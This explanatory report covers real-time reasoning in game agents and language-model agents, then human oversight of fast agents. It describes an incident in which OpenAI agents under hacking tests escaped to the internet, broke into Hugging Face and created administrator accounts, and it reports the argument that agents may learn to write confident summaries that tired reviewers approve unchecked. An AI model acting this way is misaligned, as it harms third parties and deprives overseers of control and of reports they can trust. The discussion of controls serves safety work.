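From the gate's point of view, the game is a semi-MDP in which each decision lasts k frames. The value of a state is

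V(sₜ) = E[ rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(k−1) rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γ^k V(sₜ₊ₖ) ], with k drawn from π_gate(· | sₜ)

The first terms are the rewards that arrive while the search runs and when its action takes effect. The last term is the value of the agent's next state, discounted by the number of frames that have passed. No term penalizes thinking directly. If a ghost catches Pac-Man during a search, the lost rewards and the low value of the next state reduce the total. Training methods that teach language models to limit their reasoning often have to add a separate penalty for it.

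Muppidi and colleagues first trained the planner, then froze it and trained the gate with PPO. The gate takes as input the game state, the planner network's internal representation of that state, and the network's estimate of its value.

### Results in five games

The other two games are the timed versions of Hex and Go, in which each simulation uses one tick of the player's clock. The gate chooses between 2, 8, 32 and 128 simulations in Hex, and between 16, 32, 64 and 96 in Go. A player who runs out of time must continue with the reflex policy. Scores in the first three games are averages over 100 episodes. In Hex and Go, they are expected scores in games between the methods, averaged over five clock settings, where 0.5 means the methods are evenly matched.

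| Game | Best fixed budget | Score with that budget | Score with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 128 simulations | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 64 simulations | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The gate also beat the hand-written rules that game programs use to manage their clocks. The best rule in Hex was to always search as much as possible, which scored 0.46, and the best in Go was to search most in the middle of the game, which scored 0.50. Picking budgets at random did worse than any fixed budget, so varying the thinking time doesn't help by itself.

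The gates improve on the fixed budgets by 65% in Tetris and by about 10% in Pac-Man and Snake. The two smaller gains are less certain, because they shrank when Muppidi and colleagues evaluated the gates again while testing the effect of removing some inputs. With all inputs in place, the gates scored 2,246 in Pac-Man, 44.0 in Tetris and 15.18 in Snake, which is 4%, 59% and 2% better than the same fixed budgets.

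Hex becomes easier for the gate if a player who runs out of time loses at once. Under that rule, the gate scored 0.69 on average against the most difficult fixed budget and 0.95 against the reflex policy alone. Muppidi and colleagues explain that the gate can then win largely by managing its clock, without choosing better moves, so they used the more forgiving rule for their main results.

### Near ghosts and crowded boards

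In Pac-Man, the gate allots the least thinking time when the danger is greatest. It mostly selects one frame when a ghost is nearby, tends toward two at medium distances, and can select four when the ghosts are far away. In Tetris it does the opposite. It selects one frame almost only on boards that are about 5% full, where nearly any placement will do, and selects two or four on boards that are 25 to 32% full, with stacks about 12 rows high.

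The value of computation explains both patterns. A nearby ghost makes a good move more valuable, but it also makes every frame of delay dangerous, as in the column of the first table where the penalty per step is 3. A crowded Tetris board also makes a good placement more valuable, but the pieces fall no faster. On a 20-row board, a piece above a 12-row stack still has about 8 rows to fall at one row per frame, so a four-frame search can finish before the piece lands.

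Muppidi and colleagues write that, across the games, the gate uses its computation where a poor action would have serious consequences and more search is likely to change the choice. That describes Tetris well, but it leaves out the harm that waiting can do in Pac-Man. A rule such as "think longer in dangerous situations" would therefore suit Tetris but not Pac-Man.

Snake is closer to Tetris. On open boards the gate nearly always selects a one-frame search, and it selects a three-frame search when the snake's body leaves few safe moves. Right after the snake eats and grows, the share of three-frame searches rises from 3.2% to 13.5%. In Hex and Go, the gate mostly selects the shortest search when the clock starts at 300 ticks and selects long searches much more often when it starts at 4,100.

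In Tetris the gate never selects three frames, although three is the best fixed budget. Likewise, in the invented example at the start of this section, the best single compromise isn't the best choice in any particular situation.

### Two graphics processors

During training, the game pauses while the planner searches, and the simulator then plays out the frames that the search would have taken. The simulated delay is one frame shorter than it would be in real time, so the shortest search, which runs 32 simulations and takes one frame, is treated as instantaneous.

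Muppidi and colleagues tested whether the gate also works in real time by running the game and the reflex policy on one graphics processor and the search on another. The game never paused, and the agent took the planned action on the first frame after the search finished. They tried three games, three types of processor and five speeds from 8 to 12 frames per second, without retraining.

At 9 frames per second, scores stayed close to those in simulation on all three types of GPU. A four-frame search has 444 milliseconds to finish at that speed. On an H100, the fastest of the three, searches of all lengths took 122 milliseconds on average, and 95% finished within 205 milliseconds. On the slower A40, the figures were 197 and 338 milliseconds.

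Late searches were common only when the time was very short or the game very sensitive. In Tetris on the A40, searches missed 0.05% of deadlines at 8 frames per second and 51% at 12. In Pac-Man at 12 frames per second, they missed 4% on the H100 and 30% on the A100, the middle GPU type. Pac-Man scores fell less than expected from these rates, probably because the reflex policy keeps playing while a search is late.

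### What the gate depends on

The search needs a perfect simulator to predict what state the game will be in after the reflex actions. Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake are programs, so the planner can run copies of them, but no perfect simulator exists for a street or a kitchen. Muppidi and colleagues suggest using a learned model instead, but its errors would add up over the frames of a search. This would make long searches less useful, an effect that their experiments don't include.

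The result also depends heavily on the frozen planner. In Tetris with a two-frame budget, a planner trained with one-frame searches scored 85.0, while one trained with two-frame searches scored 11.4. That difference is far larger than any gain from the gate. Muppidi and colleagues tried several planners for each of the three moving games and kept the best. They leave joint training of the planner and the gate to future work. They also chose the possible budgets by hand, and the method requires knowing in advance how long each one takes.

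Tree search is an anytime algorithm, meaning it can stop at any moment, but the gate doesn't use this property. Once the gate has chosen to search for four frames, the search runs for all four. If something unexpected happens in the second frame, the reflex policy can respond immediately, but the agent still carries out the planned action at the end. A gate that could also cancel a search would avoid this. It would have to run on every frame, which should be practical for such a small network.

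## Training and testing language-model agents while the clock runs

A language-model agent thinks by writing text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and acts only when the text reaches an action. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, may produce thousands of tokens first. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured speed of about 21 tokens per second on the online service of the Chinese company DeepSeek. At that speed, 8,000 tokens take more than six minutes.

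Most training tasks for these models wait that long without any penalty, so training favors longer reasoning whenever it improves the answer.

### Three games with tokens as the clock

Wen and colleagues built Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three small games, to find out what happens when the task doesn't wait for the agent. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and goes back to the start after a collision. In Snake, the apples disappear after a while. In Overcooked, the agent prepares soup with a partner who follows a script. Each game has easy, medium and hard levels.

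The clock measures time in tokens, so results don't depend on how busy a server is. A game advances one step each time the agent has had time to write a set number of tokens, from 32,000 at low time pressure to 4,000 at high. The default action is to keep moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and to stand still in Overcooked.

Wen and colleagues compared two kinds of agent, running each setting 32 times. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, a model without long reasoning, and answers at every step. The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which thinks for as long as it needs, then outputs a sequence of moves. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result in any run of that game.

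At medium difficulty, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step to 0.05 with 4,000. In one game of Snake, it reasoned correctly about a position the snake had already left, and its plan led into a wall. The reactive agent's answers always fit into a step, so time pressure didn't affect it. But with 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, because it tended to take the nearest apple even when that left the snake trapped.

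An agent that cut R1's reasoning off after 4,000 tokens averaged 0.01, because unfinished reasoning rarely contains a usable action. Another version had R1 write a short program to choose the moves. The program scored 0.96 with 16,000 tokens per step in Freeway, where a simple search finds the best route, but only 0.23 in Snake.

### AgileThinker's two threads

Wen and colleagues' method, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. R1 reasons without interruption. Near the end of each step, V3 receives the latest game state and whatever R1 has written so far, and picks one action before the deadline. If a step lasts 8,000 tokens and V3 gets the last 2,000, V3 starts after R1 has been writing for 6,000. V3 can therefore use a half-finished plan, unlike the reflex policy in Muppidi and colleagues' agent, which acts without seeing the unfinished search.

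These are averages over the three games at medium difficulty:

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

AgileThinker also coped better with harder games, though its score still fell from 0.88 on easy games to 0.50 on hard ones. Because its two models write at the same time, it can produce more tokens per step than the other two agents. Wen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the two models taking turns within a single token allowance, and AgileThinker still beat both other agents in all three games.

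AgileThinker's lead shrinks when steps are shortest, and it sometimes falls behind. In Snake with 4,000 tokens per step, V3 alone scored 0.48 and AgileThinker scored 0.42. With a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on hard games at the same speed, the reactive agent averaged 0.42 and AgileThinker averaged 0.39.

AgileThinker kept its lead when Wen and colleagues replaced the token clock with a real one, but each step then lasted six minutes, so a full game of 100 steps takes ten hours. The results are better evidence about slowly changing situations than about arcade games at their normal speed.

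### Training against a running clock

AgileThinker changes how finished models run, while Schneider and colleagues changed the training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, on versions of Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game. The steps were much shorter, at 50 to 400 tokens. Each game had three training tasks and a fourth that the model saw only in the final test. Their approach, real-time reasoning training, has three parts.

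The first is to collect the training games with the clock running, so that slow reasoning can lose a game.

The second is to add new observations while the model is reasoning. In ordinary training, the model receives a new observation only after it has acted. If it spends three steps reasoning about a gap in the traffic, it bases its decision on a state that is three steps old. Schneider and colleagues insert each new state into the model's text as soon as the game produces it, so the model can notice that the gap has closed and change its decision before it acts.

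The third is to shorten each time step gradually during training. The step starts at 1,600 tokens and shrinks by the same proportion after every 40 of the 640 training updates. For a target of 50 tokens, it shrinks by about 19.5% each time, from 1,600 tokens to 1,288, then 1,037, and so on.

In Snake, they added these parts one at a time. The table gives the share of the possible reward:

| Training | Practiced tasks: 200 tokens | 100 | 50 | New task: 200 tokens | 100 | 50 |
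|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + running clock | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + observations in mid-reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual tightening | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The model that trained on games that waited for it earned almost nothing at the two faster speeds. Training with the clock running helped at every speed and made the biggest difference, 48 percentage points on average. Giving the model new observations while it reasoned added 10 points on average, mostly at 200 tokens per step. These observations may have helped less at the faster speeds because a model that trains only under high time pressure learns to answer within one step, so few observations arrive while it is still reasoning. Gradually tightening the time limit added another 17 points, mostly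 at 100 and 50 tokens per step on the practiced tasks. Schneider and colleagues always added the parts in this order, so the table doesn't show how much gradual tightening would help without the new observations.

They also sorted the failures on Frogger's new task into real-time errors, where a car hits the frog while the model is still reasoning, and logic errors, where the frog moves in front of a car. At 50 tokens per step, the model trained on games that wait for each move lost every game to real-time errors. A model that always had to answer within one step made no real-time errors but lost 76% of its games to logic errors. The model with all three parts won 69% of its games, losing 19% to real-time errors and 12% to logic errors.

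The training schedule ends at the speed used in the test, so each result comes from a model trained for that speed. These results don't show whether one model could adjust to several speeds. Gradually tightening the time limit also requires control over how fast the world moves, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real street.

### Why AgileThinker leads in one study and trails in the other

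Schneider and colleagues included AgileThinker in their comparison. Averaged over all speeds, it earned 18% of the possible reward on the new tasks, no more than the model trained on games that wait for each move. The model given real-time reasoning training earned 83%.

The difference in time scales explains much of this. The longest step Schneider and colleagues tested was 400 tokens, a tenth of the shortest that Wen and colleagues used. Wen and colleagues found that V3 needed roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens per step to make good use of R1's reasoning, and that AgileThinker scored low when V3 had only 500. AgileThinker's lead over the reactive agent was already disappearing at 4,000 tokens per step, so its poor results at 400 and below are about what we would expect from Wen and colleagues' results.

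The preparation was also unequal. Schneider and colleagues built their AgileThinker from the model trained on games that wait for the agent to act. That model had practiced the games but not choosing an action from half-finished reasoning, which is demanding for a 4-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's models are far larger and may be able to do it without practice.

Practice also explains why the two studies got opposite results from cutting reasoning off at a limit. In the first, the cutoff ruined R1's play. In the second, it was the strongest rival to real-time reasoning training, matching that method at 400 tokens per step and reaching 61% on the new tasks overall. Wen and colleagues imposed the limit on an already trained model, whereas Schneider and colleagues trained their model with the limit in place, so it learned to finish in time.

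The two studies are compatible. AgileThinker is worth trying when the model has time to generate thousands of tokens per step and nobody can retrain it. For shorter steps, the evidence for training against the clock is much stronger, though it comes from only one small model in two simple games. The fairest comparison would train AgileThinker's two threads together with the clock running, which neither study did.

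### Phone assistants, traders and fighters

Everyday tasks can have deadlines too. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, where messages arrive and time passes while the model writes. One task is to ask colleagues who should order a cab and order one if nobody replies within three minutes.

OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse on these timed tasks the more it reasoned, although reasoning helped it with ordinary sequences of actions:

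| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Ordinary tasks | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When Froger and colleagues treated the models' answers as instant, GPT-5 at the high setting rose from 0% to 34.4% on the timed tasks, overtaking Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Both still failed most of the timed tasks, partly because some tasks require several actions at almost the same moment and the test software allowed only one at a time. These models all date from 2025, and Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* lists no submission later than September of that year.

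Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, measured how much speed affects performance in two other tasks. They used Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and made them faster by storing their numbers with fewer bits, which also makes them less accurate. In a simulated stock market, where faster agents get better prices, a 14-billion-parameter model that responded in 713 milliseconds had the best result, earning 26.5% in a day. A 7-billion-parameter model that responded in 394 milliseconds lost 12.9%, while a slower version of the same 7-billion-parameter model, at 619 milliseconds, lost only 3.3%.

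In the fighting game Street Fighter, a much smaller model won, with 3 billion parameters and a response time of 195 milliseconds. A model with 1.5 billion parameters responded in 142 milliseconds but fought worse. Its extra speed helped little because the game accepts only about five actions per second. In both tasks, the fastest model lost to a slower one that made better decisions.

The trading profits don't show what the models would earn in real markets, because Kang and colleagues simulated two stocks on a single day and assumed that prices worsen linearly with response time. According to *Agentic Trading*, a 2026 survey, high-frequency trading requires decisions within microseconds, thousands of times faster than any of these models.

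### Results for newer models

Two teams published tests with almost the same name in October 2026. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario and Tetris. The models receive a text description of the game, and each command stays active until the next one arrives.

Pausing the games while a model responded changed which of two models mostly did better. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, took 19 seconds per response. Jev, a decision model that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing text, took half a second. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types. With the games running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, compared with 13.5 for Jev. But speed alone didn't decide the ranking among the fast models. The best average, 16.6, came from a decision model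 that took 0.82 seconds, while the fastest model took 0.25 seconds and scored 7.4.

Pan and colleagues then used the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, to teach the fast one, Jev. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried corrections in paused games, and wrote instructions for Jev. They kept new instructions only if Jev's score improved on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average on the final test rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with improvements in all six types of game. The slow reasoning no longer delays actions because it takes place before the game starts. This works only where the slow model can practice, and 24 points is still far from the target of 100.

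*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 30 web tasks and 20 games. Every second, agents receive a screenshot and a list of the elements they can use. In one task, the agent must win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. With time passing as it would in actual use, the best of the 12 models completed 44% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra, set to reason at length, was the most reliable and succeeded on all three attempts at 36% of tasks.

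Pausing the clock made a large difference here too. Claude Opus 5, also set to reason at length, completed 70% of tasks with the clock paused and 14% with it running. Tang and colleagues also used a token clock, which advances one second for every 64 tokens. On that clock, more reasoning lowered Claude Opus 5's completion rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. A rule such as "reason less when time is short" would therefore have helped Claude Opus 5 and hurt Kimi K3.

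Extra time wouldn't fix every failure. Tang and colleagues used an AI judge to classify 2,326 failed attempts, and it attributed 41% to problems with timing. In the largest group of timing failures, the model reasoned for too long. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, was given a 10-second limit for a move in the board game Gomoku but took 12.5 seconds to recheck the coordinates. In other failures, the model had current information but didn't use it. GPT-5.6 Sol had closed bookings for a canceled cruise when an update reopened them. The model received a screenshot showing the change six seconds later but moved on without closing them again.

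People completed 72% of the games, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, however, people succeeded 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules.

Earlier tests with whole commercial games gave much lower scores. OpenCV reports that the best model of 2025 completed 0.48% of VideoGameBench, a set of games from the 1990s, in real time and 1.6% when the games paused for it. The model clearly had problems besides slow responses, since it made little progress even when it had all the time it needed.

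### Models that listen while they think

*StreamingThinker* (2025) describes language models that reason while they read, and suggests using them in voice assistants that start reasoning about a sentence before the speaker has finished it. This resembles the work of Schneider and colleagues, in which observations arrive while the model is reasoning. Such an assistant must also be able to drop a conclusion it reached mid-sentence if the speaker then adds a condition such as "but not on Friday".

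Tests of such models mostly measure how well they converse and handle interruptions. Tang and colleagues included two of them, GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, in a comparison of six models on their web tasks and games. With real time passing and more reasoning allowed, the two ranked third and joint fourth. On the token clock they ranked fifth and sixth, so the speed at which they produce tokens probably explains much of their higher ranking in real time. That speed is still a real advantage for users. The test also skipped any screenshots that arrived while a model was writing, so these models could not use new input in the middle of a response.

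### Screens that change before the click

An agent that operates a computer usually takes a screenshot, reasons about it, and clicks at a position. If a banner loads in the meantime and pushes the page down, the click may land on a different button. The agent has no sign that the page moved, because its screenshot was taken before the banner loaded.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes a check just before each action. A program takes a new screenshot and cancels the action if the screen has changed unexpectedly. The check needs no change to the model. It has to ignore harmless changes, such as a blinking cursor or a clock, but no single way of comparing images does this and still catches every important change.

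This check shortens the risky period from the model's entire reasoning time to the moment between the second screenshot and the click, but it can't make a slow agent fast enough. In an auction where the price changes every second, an agent that reasons for five seconds and cancels after every change would never bid. It would do better to check only what matters for the action, such as whether the price is still below its limit and the button is still in the same place.

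### How to run a fair test

These experiments suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to compare agents while time passes:

1. Choose a clock and say what it counts. Real time answers whether an agent works in practice, including the effects of its server. To keep server failures out, Froger and colleagues pause the simulation during each response and then move it forward by the time the response took. *OmniGameArena* (2026), a set of video-game tests, uses a similar method, but only for models whose pure inference time is known. Otherwise, a model could lose because of a slow network connection.

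2. Fix the default action and use it for every agent. Pan and colleagues keep the last command active, so Mario may run on into an enemy, while Tang and colleagues substitute "wait". Scores under these two rules aren't comparable. It also helps to test an agent that never does anything except the default, because some slow agents may do no better.

3. Test several speeds, including a paused version. The paused score measures how well the agent chooses when it has time, and the other scores measure how much of that survives. One speed can be misleading, since the planning agent beat AgileThinker at 32,000 tokens per step and lost badly at 8,000.

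4. Keep the opponents the same. In *ROAR* (2026), a test with a multiplayer shooting game, every model's average score fell when the game stopped waiting. Yet two small models held steady or improved slightly in the competitive levels, where an agent's score also depends on how much the clock slows its opponents.

5. Record how old each observation is when the action based on it takes effect. Pan and colleagues call this the action age.

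6. If the clock counts tokens, compare it with real time on the system that will run the agent.

The last check matters most for short steps. Wen and colleagues found that time on DeepSeek's service increased almost perfectly linearly with the number of tokens, at 0.047 seconds per token plus a constant of about 335 seconds. In a run of 100 steps with 8,000 tokens each, the constant is less than 1% of the total time. With 50 tokens per step, the tokens would take about 237 seconds, which is less than the constant that the token clock leaves out. Schneider and colleagues cite this relationship to justify their token clock, but their steps are far shorter than those Wen and colleagues measured.

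Models also generate tokens at different speeds. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 1,501 tokens in its 12.5 seconds of Gomoku, or about 120 per second. Tang and colleagues' token clock would have counted the same text as 23 seconds.

A tester can measure both parts by timing answers of different lengths and fitting

time per action = b + cN

where N is the number of tokens, c the time per token, and b the time that doesn't depend on N, such as sending and reading the screenshot. If b is half a second and c is 0.01 seconds, a one-second step leaves time for 50 tokens. A half-second step leaves time for none.

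## Agents that act faster than people can respond

A language model that reasons for ten seconds is slow compared with an arcade game but fast compared with a supervisor who has to notice a problem, understand it and find the right way to stop it. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting and the world keeps changing. The supervisor's response time is therefore also a delay, usually a much longer one than the agent's.

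### Counting the actions before a stop

The number of actions an agent takes between its first mistake and the moment someone stops it is

exposure = r × (t_notice + t_decide + t_stop)

where r is the number of actions per second and the three times are how long people take to notice the mistake, decide what to do, and stop the agent. An agent that takes 10 actions per second, with a supervisor who needs 90 seconds in all, takes 900 more actions.

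Suppose an agent takes 10 actions per second, and its supervisor needs 60 seconds to notice a problem, 20 to decide what to do and 10 to stop the agent. An off switch that works in 1 second would prevent 90 actions, while an alarm that cuts the time to notice from 60 seconds to 5 would prevent 550. The agent also takes 200 actions while the supervisor is deciding, so the decision is based on outdated information.

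Exposure counts actions but doesn't measure the harm they cause. Nine hundred web searches may do no damage, while a single command can delete a database.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how an automated router at Knight went wrong on August 1, 2012. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had old code that could no longer tell when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more of the smaller orders.

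In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. Spread over the 45 minutes, the trades and losses averaged nearly 1,500 trades and $170,000 per second. At that rate, a 90-second response would have allowed about 130,000 trades and cost about $15 million.

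Knight's staff could have noticed sooner. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second. The monitoring program gave no alarm and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. The program also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

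The staff then tried to find the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

### Five seconds in the flash crash

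On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The chairman of the exchange operator CME Group gave the US Senate a timeline for the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index (Duffy, 2010). At one point the price fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly 500 milliseconds, about twice an average person's reaction time. An automatic rule then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

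In a statement on the joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures, CME Group (2010) urged all markets to adopt similar pauses. CME was recommending its own rule, and although the timing is consistent with the pause having helped, nobody knows how the price would have moved without it.

According to SEC testimony, the stock exchanges also repaired some of the damage afterwards by canceling trades in 286 securities. They canceled only trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before that period, so a sale at 59% below that price still stood.

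### What carries over to learning agents

Neither case involved reinforcement learning agents. Knight's router followed fixed rules and failed because of a botched installation. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues conclude in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency trading didn't cause the crash. So the two cases are poor evidence of how often, or how, a learned policy will fail.

The exposure formula also applies to AI agents, because it doesn't depend on why a system makes mistakes. Diagnosing an AI agent while it is running is probably at least as hard as diagnosing a router. The remedies are harder to transfer. Every order on an exchange has a price and a size that a program can check, and the exchange can pause its own market. An agent that controls a computer can take many kinds of actions, often with no number that measures how dangerous they are, and nobody can pause everything it affects.

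### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A technical report by OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to agents in an earlier run of the same test. They decide that the run can continue. |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI takes the internal service that the agents had compromised offline. |
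| July 7 | Hacking tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents gain access to the public internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| July 19 | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and blocks the test. |
| July 23 | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work with this family of models. |
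| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version. |

It took much longer to notice the agents than to begin stopping them. Eleven days passed between July 8 and the alert on July 19, and OpenAI blocked the test a day later. Blocking the test wasn't enough, because OpenAI's staff still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and the last version of the model ran for another nine days. At Hugging Face, the agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

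The agents averaged one action every 12 seconds, which is not especially fast, based on The Decoder's report of about 17,600 actions in two and a half days. Fortune (2026) dates the attack from July 9 to 13, which would make the average even slower. There may have been much faster bursts, but at these averages the exposure was large mainly because people took so long to notice. The agents still gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

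Reading a record of that many actions is also slow. At 10 seconds each, one person would need about 49 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI tools helped the company reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it needed to analyze, so it switched to a model on its own computers. It recommends having such a model ready before an incident. The break-in had spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

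### Approval before an action

If a person has to approve every action, the agent can't take 900 wrong ones before anybody notices. But a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request can handle only 120 per hour, while an agent that takes 10 actions per second would produce 36,000. The agent must either work 300 times more slowly or ask about only one action in 300.

The world can change while an agent waits for approval. Suppose an agent asks to buy a machine part for $40, and the manager approves after lunch. If the price has risen to $55 by then, the manager has approved a purchase the agent can no longer make. As with stale screenshots, it can help for the agent to check again, in this case by looking at the price just before it buys. The manager could also give conditional approval, such as "buy it if it costs less than $42 before 3 p.m."

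Waiting for an answer can do harm. If an agent that manages a building detects a burst pipe and asks permission to close the valve, water keeps running until someone replies. The agent should probably close the valve and then report it, because a person can easily open it again. This argument wouldn't justify deleting files to free space on a full disk, because they may be impossible to recover.

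### Automatic limits and circuit breakers

Automatic controls can act before the supervisor has noticed anything. The table shows how they would change the example with 10 actions per second and a 90-second response:

| Control | Actions before the agent stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 900 | someone has to watch constantly |
| Limit of 1 action per second | 90 | the agent's work takes up to ten times as long |
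| Limit of 200 actions between reviews | at most 200 | long tasks stop until someone has time for a review |
| Circuit breaker that reacts in half a second | 5 | false alarms interrupt useful work |

A limit on how fast each agent acts doesn't limit how many actions a group of agents can take. Bolling (2026), in *When the machine should stop and call a human*, reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with each other in the July incident. If each were limited to one action per second, together they could still take about 1,200 per second. The SEC rule that Knight violated requires limits for the whole firm, and the firm's systems must enforce them before an order reaches the market.

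A simple control, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, could have caught Knight's error. Knowing where such controls are needed is harder. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk had accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added controls to that system but didn't broadly review its other systems. The SEC noted that the firm also had no way to test whether its systems were using stale data.

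A circuit breaker stops a system when some measurement crosses a threshold, and people look for the cause afterwards. In the flash crash, a circuit breaker paused trading in one contract for five seconds. Trading became turn-based during the pause, because the price stood still while traders reconsidered. CME Group's Velocity Logic, a current version of the idea, lets customers enter, change and cancel orders during a pause, so they can correct their orders before trading resumes. They couldn't do this if the exchange switched everything off.

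For AI agents, the main difficulty is choosing what to measure. On June 27, OpenAI's security tool detected suspicious network activity, but it only raised an alert, and staff let the run continue. A circuit breaker would have stopped the run until someone investigated. If the alarm had been false, OpenAI would have lost some testing time. A second AI system can also watch for dangerous actions. OpenAI didn't use its automatic reviewer during the test, but later ran it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of them. Those records came from an attack that OpenAI already knew about, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in everyday use.

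### Safe defaults

When a control stops an agent, the default action that follows has to remain safe until a person responds. Disconnecting Knight's router would have prevented new trades, but the firm would still have owned shares whose prices kept changing. The longer its staff took to decide what to do with them, the more the firm could have gained or lost.

Stopping in the middle of a task can also leave things in a worse state than finishing or never starting. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database and stops halfway, neither database is complete. It would be better to finish or undo the current batch before stopping. This makes stopping slower, and a misbehaving agent may not clean up correctly, so a separate program should handle the cleanup, and the designer should test that program in advance.

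### Can people do the job?

Laws and guidelines often rely on human oversight. The EU's AI Act calls for people who can monitor high-risk systems, interpret their outputs, and intervene or override them when necessary. This oversight is useful because agents can combine actions in more ways than anyone can test beforehand, so some mistakes will appear only when the agent is working.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three forms of oversight. A person who approves each decision has the most control, but may approve requests without properly reviewing them when there are too many. A person who watches and steps in when necessary slows the agent less, but has to stay vigilant, and vigilance declines over time. A person who sets goals and reviews overall results can supervise many agents, but discovers harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining all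 three and keeping individual approval for decisions that exceed a set value or affect vulnerable people.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agent designs wear down the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to read long records of fast-moving work and approve one request after another, until they stop paying close attention. They also get less practice at the task, so they become worse at spotting errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automation in 1983, pointing out that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

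Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If a developer counts approvals as evidence of good work, an agent can learn to write confident summaries that a tired person will approve without checking. This can happen without the developer intending it, because approval is easier to measure than careful review.

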